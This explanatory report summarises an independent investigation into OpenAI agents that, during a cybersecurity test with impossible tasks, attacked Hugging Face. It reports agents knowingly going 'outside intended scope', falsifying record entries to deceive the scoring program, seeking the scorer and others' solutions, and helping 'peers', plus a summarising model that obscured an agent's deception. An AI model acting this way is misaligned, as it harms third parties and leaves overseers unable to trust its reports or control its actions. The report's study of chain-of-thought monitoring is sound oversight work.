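After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators used the agents' written reasoning as evidence (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They examined about 1,300 records of agents at work, each with its unedited chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other, so they could compare what an agent wrote privately with what it told others and what it did.

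OpenAI gave agents a cybersecurity test in which some tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents attacked another company while looking for ways to pass anyway. Their chains of thought were good evidence that the attack was not a misunderstanding. Many wrote that attacking another company went beyond their task. One noted that it was "outside intended scope" and continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. That sentence might not reveal everything that drove the agent's decision, but it shows that the agent recognized the limit before crossing it, which a list of its actions could not have shown.

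The investigators also studied motives by having AI agents classify the reasoning texts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. In 97 cases the text expressed interest in the program that scored the test, and in 89 it expressed interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

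In one respect the reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions. The agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, apparently as small tests of whether they could deceive the scoring program. They showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and some described in it how well the falsified entries had worked. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their chains of thought. If so, a developer that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning might lose this kind of evidence.

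It was much harder to establish what the agents had *not* been thinking. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but they couldn't rule out more serious deception, because a model that can follow a hint without mentioning it might also pursue an aim without mentioning it. The usual test is to change something and run the model again, but the investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

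Most records were also far too long for three people to read in six days, often running to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but said they might have missed some. They were relying on one model's account of another model's account, and either could have left out something important.

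Some agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", but even a complete and faithful chain of thought would not have shown why they had that tendency. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain it, but the investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that METR, where two of the investigators work, wants separate inquiries into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators would need the training records for this, because an agent's reasoning describes at most what it did with the tendencies it already had.
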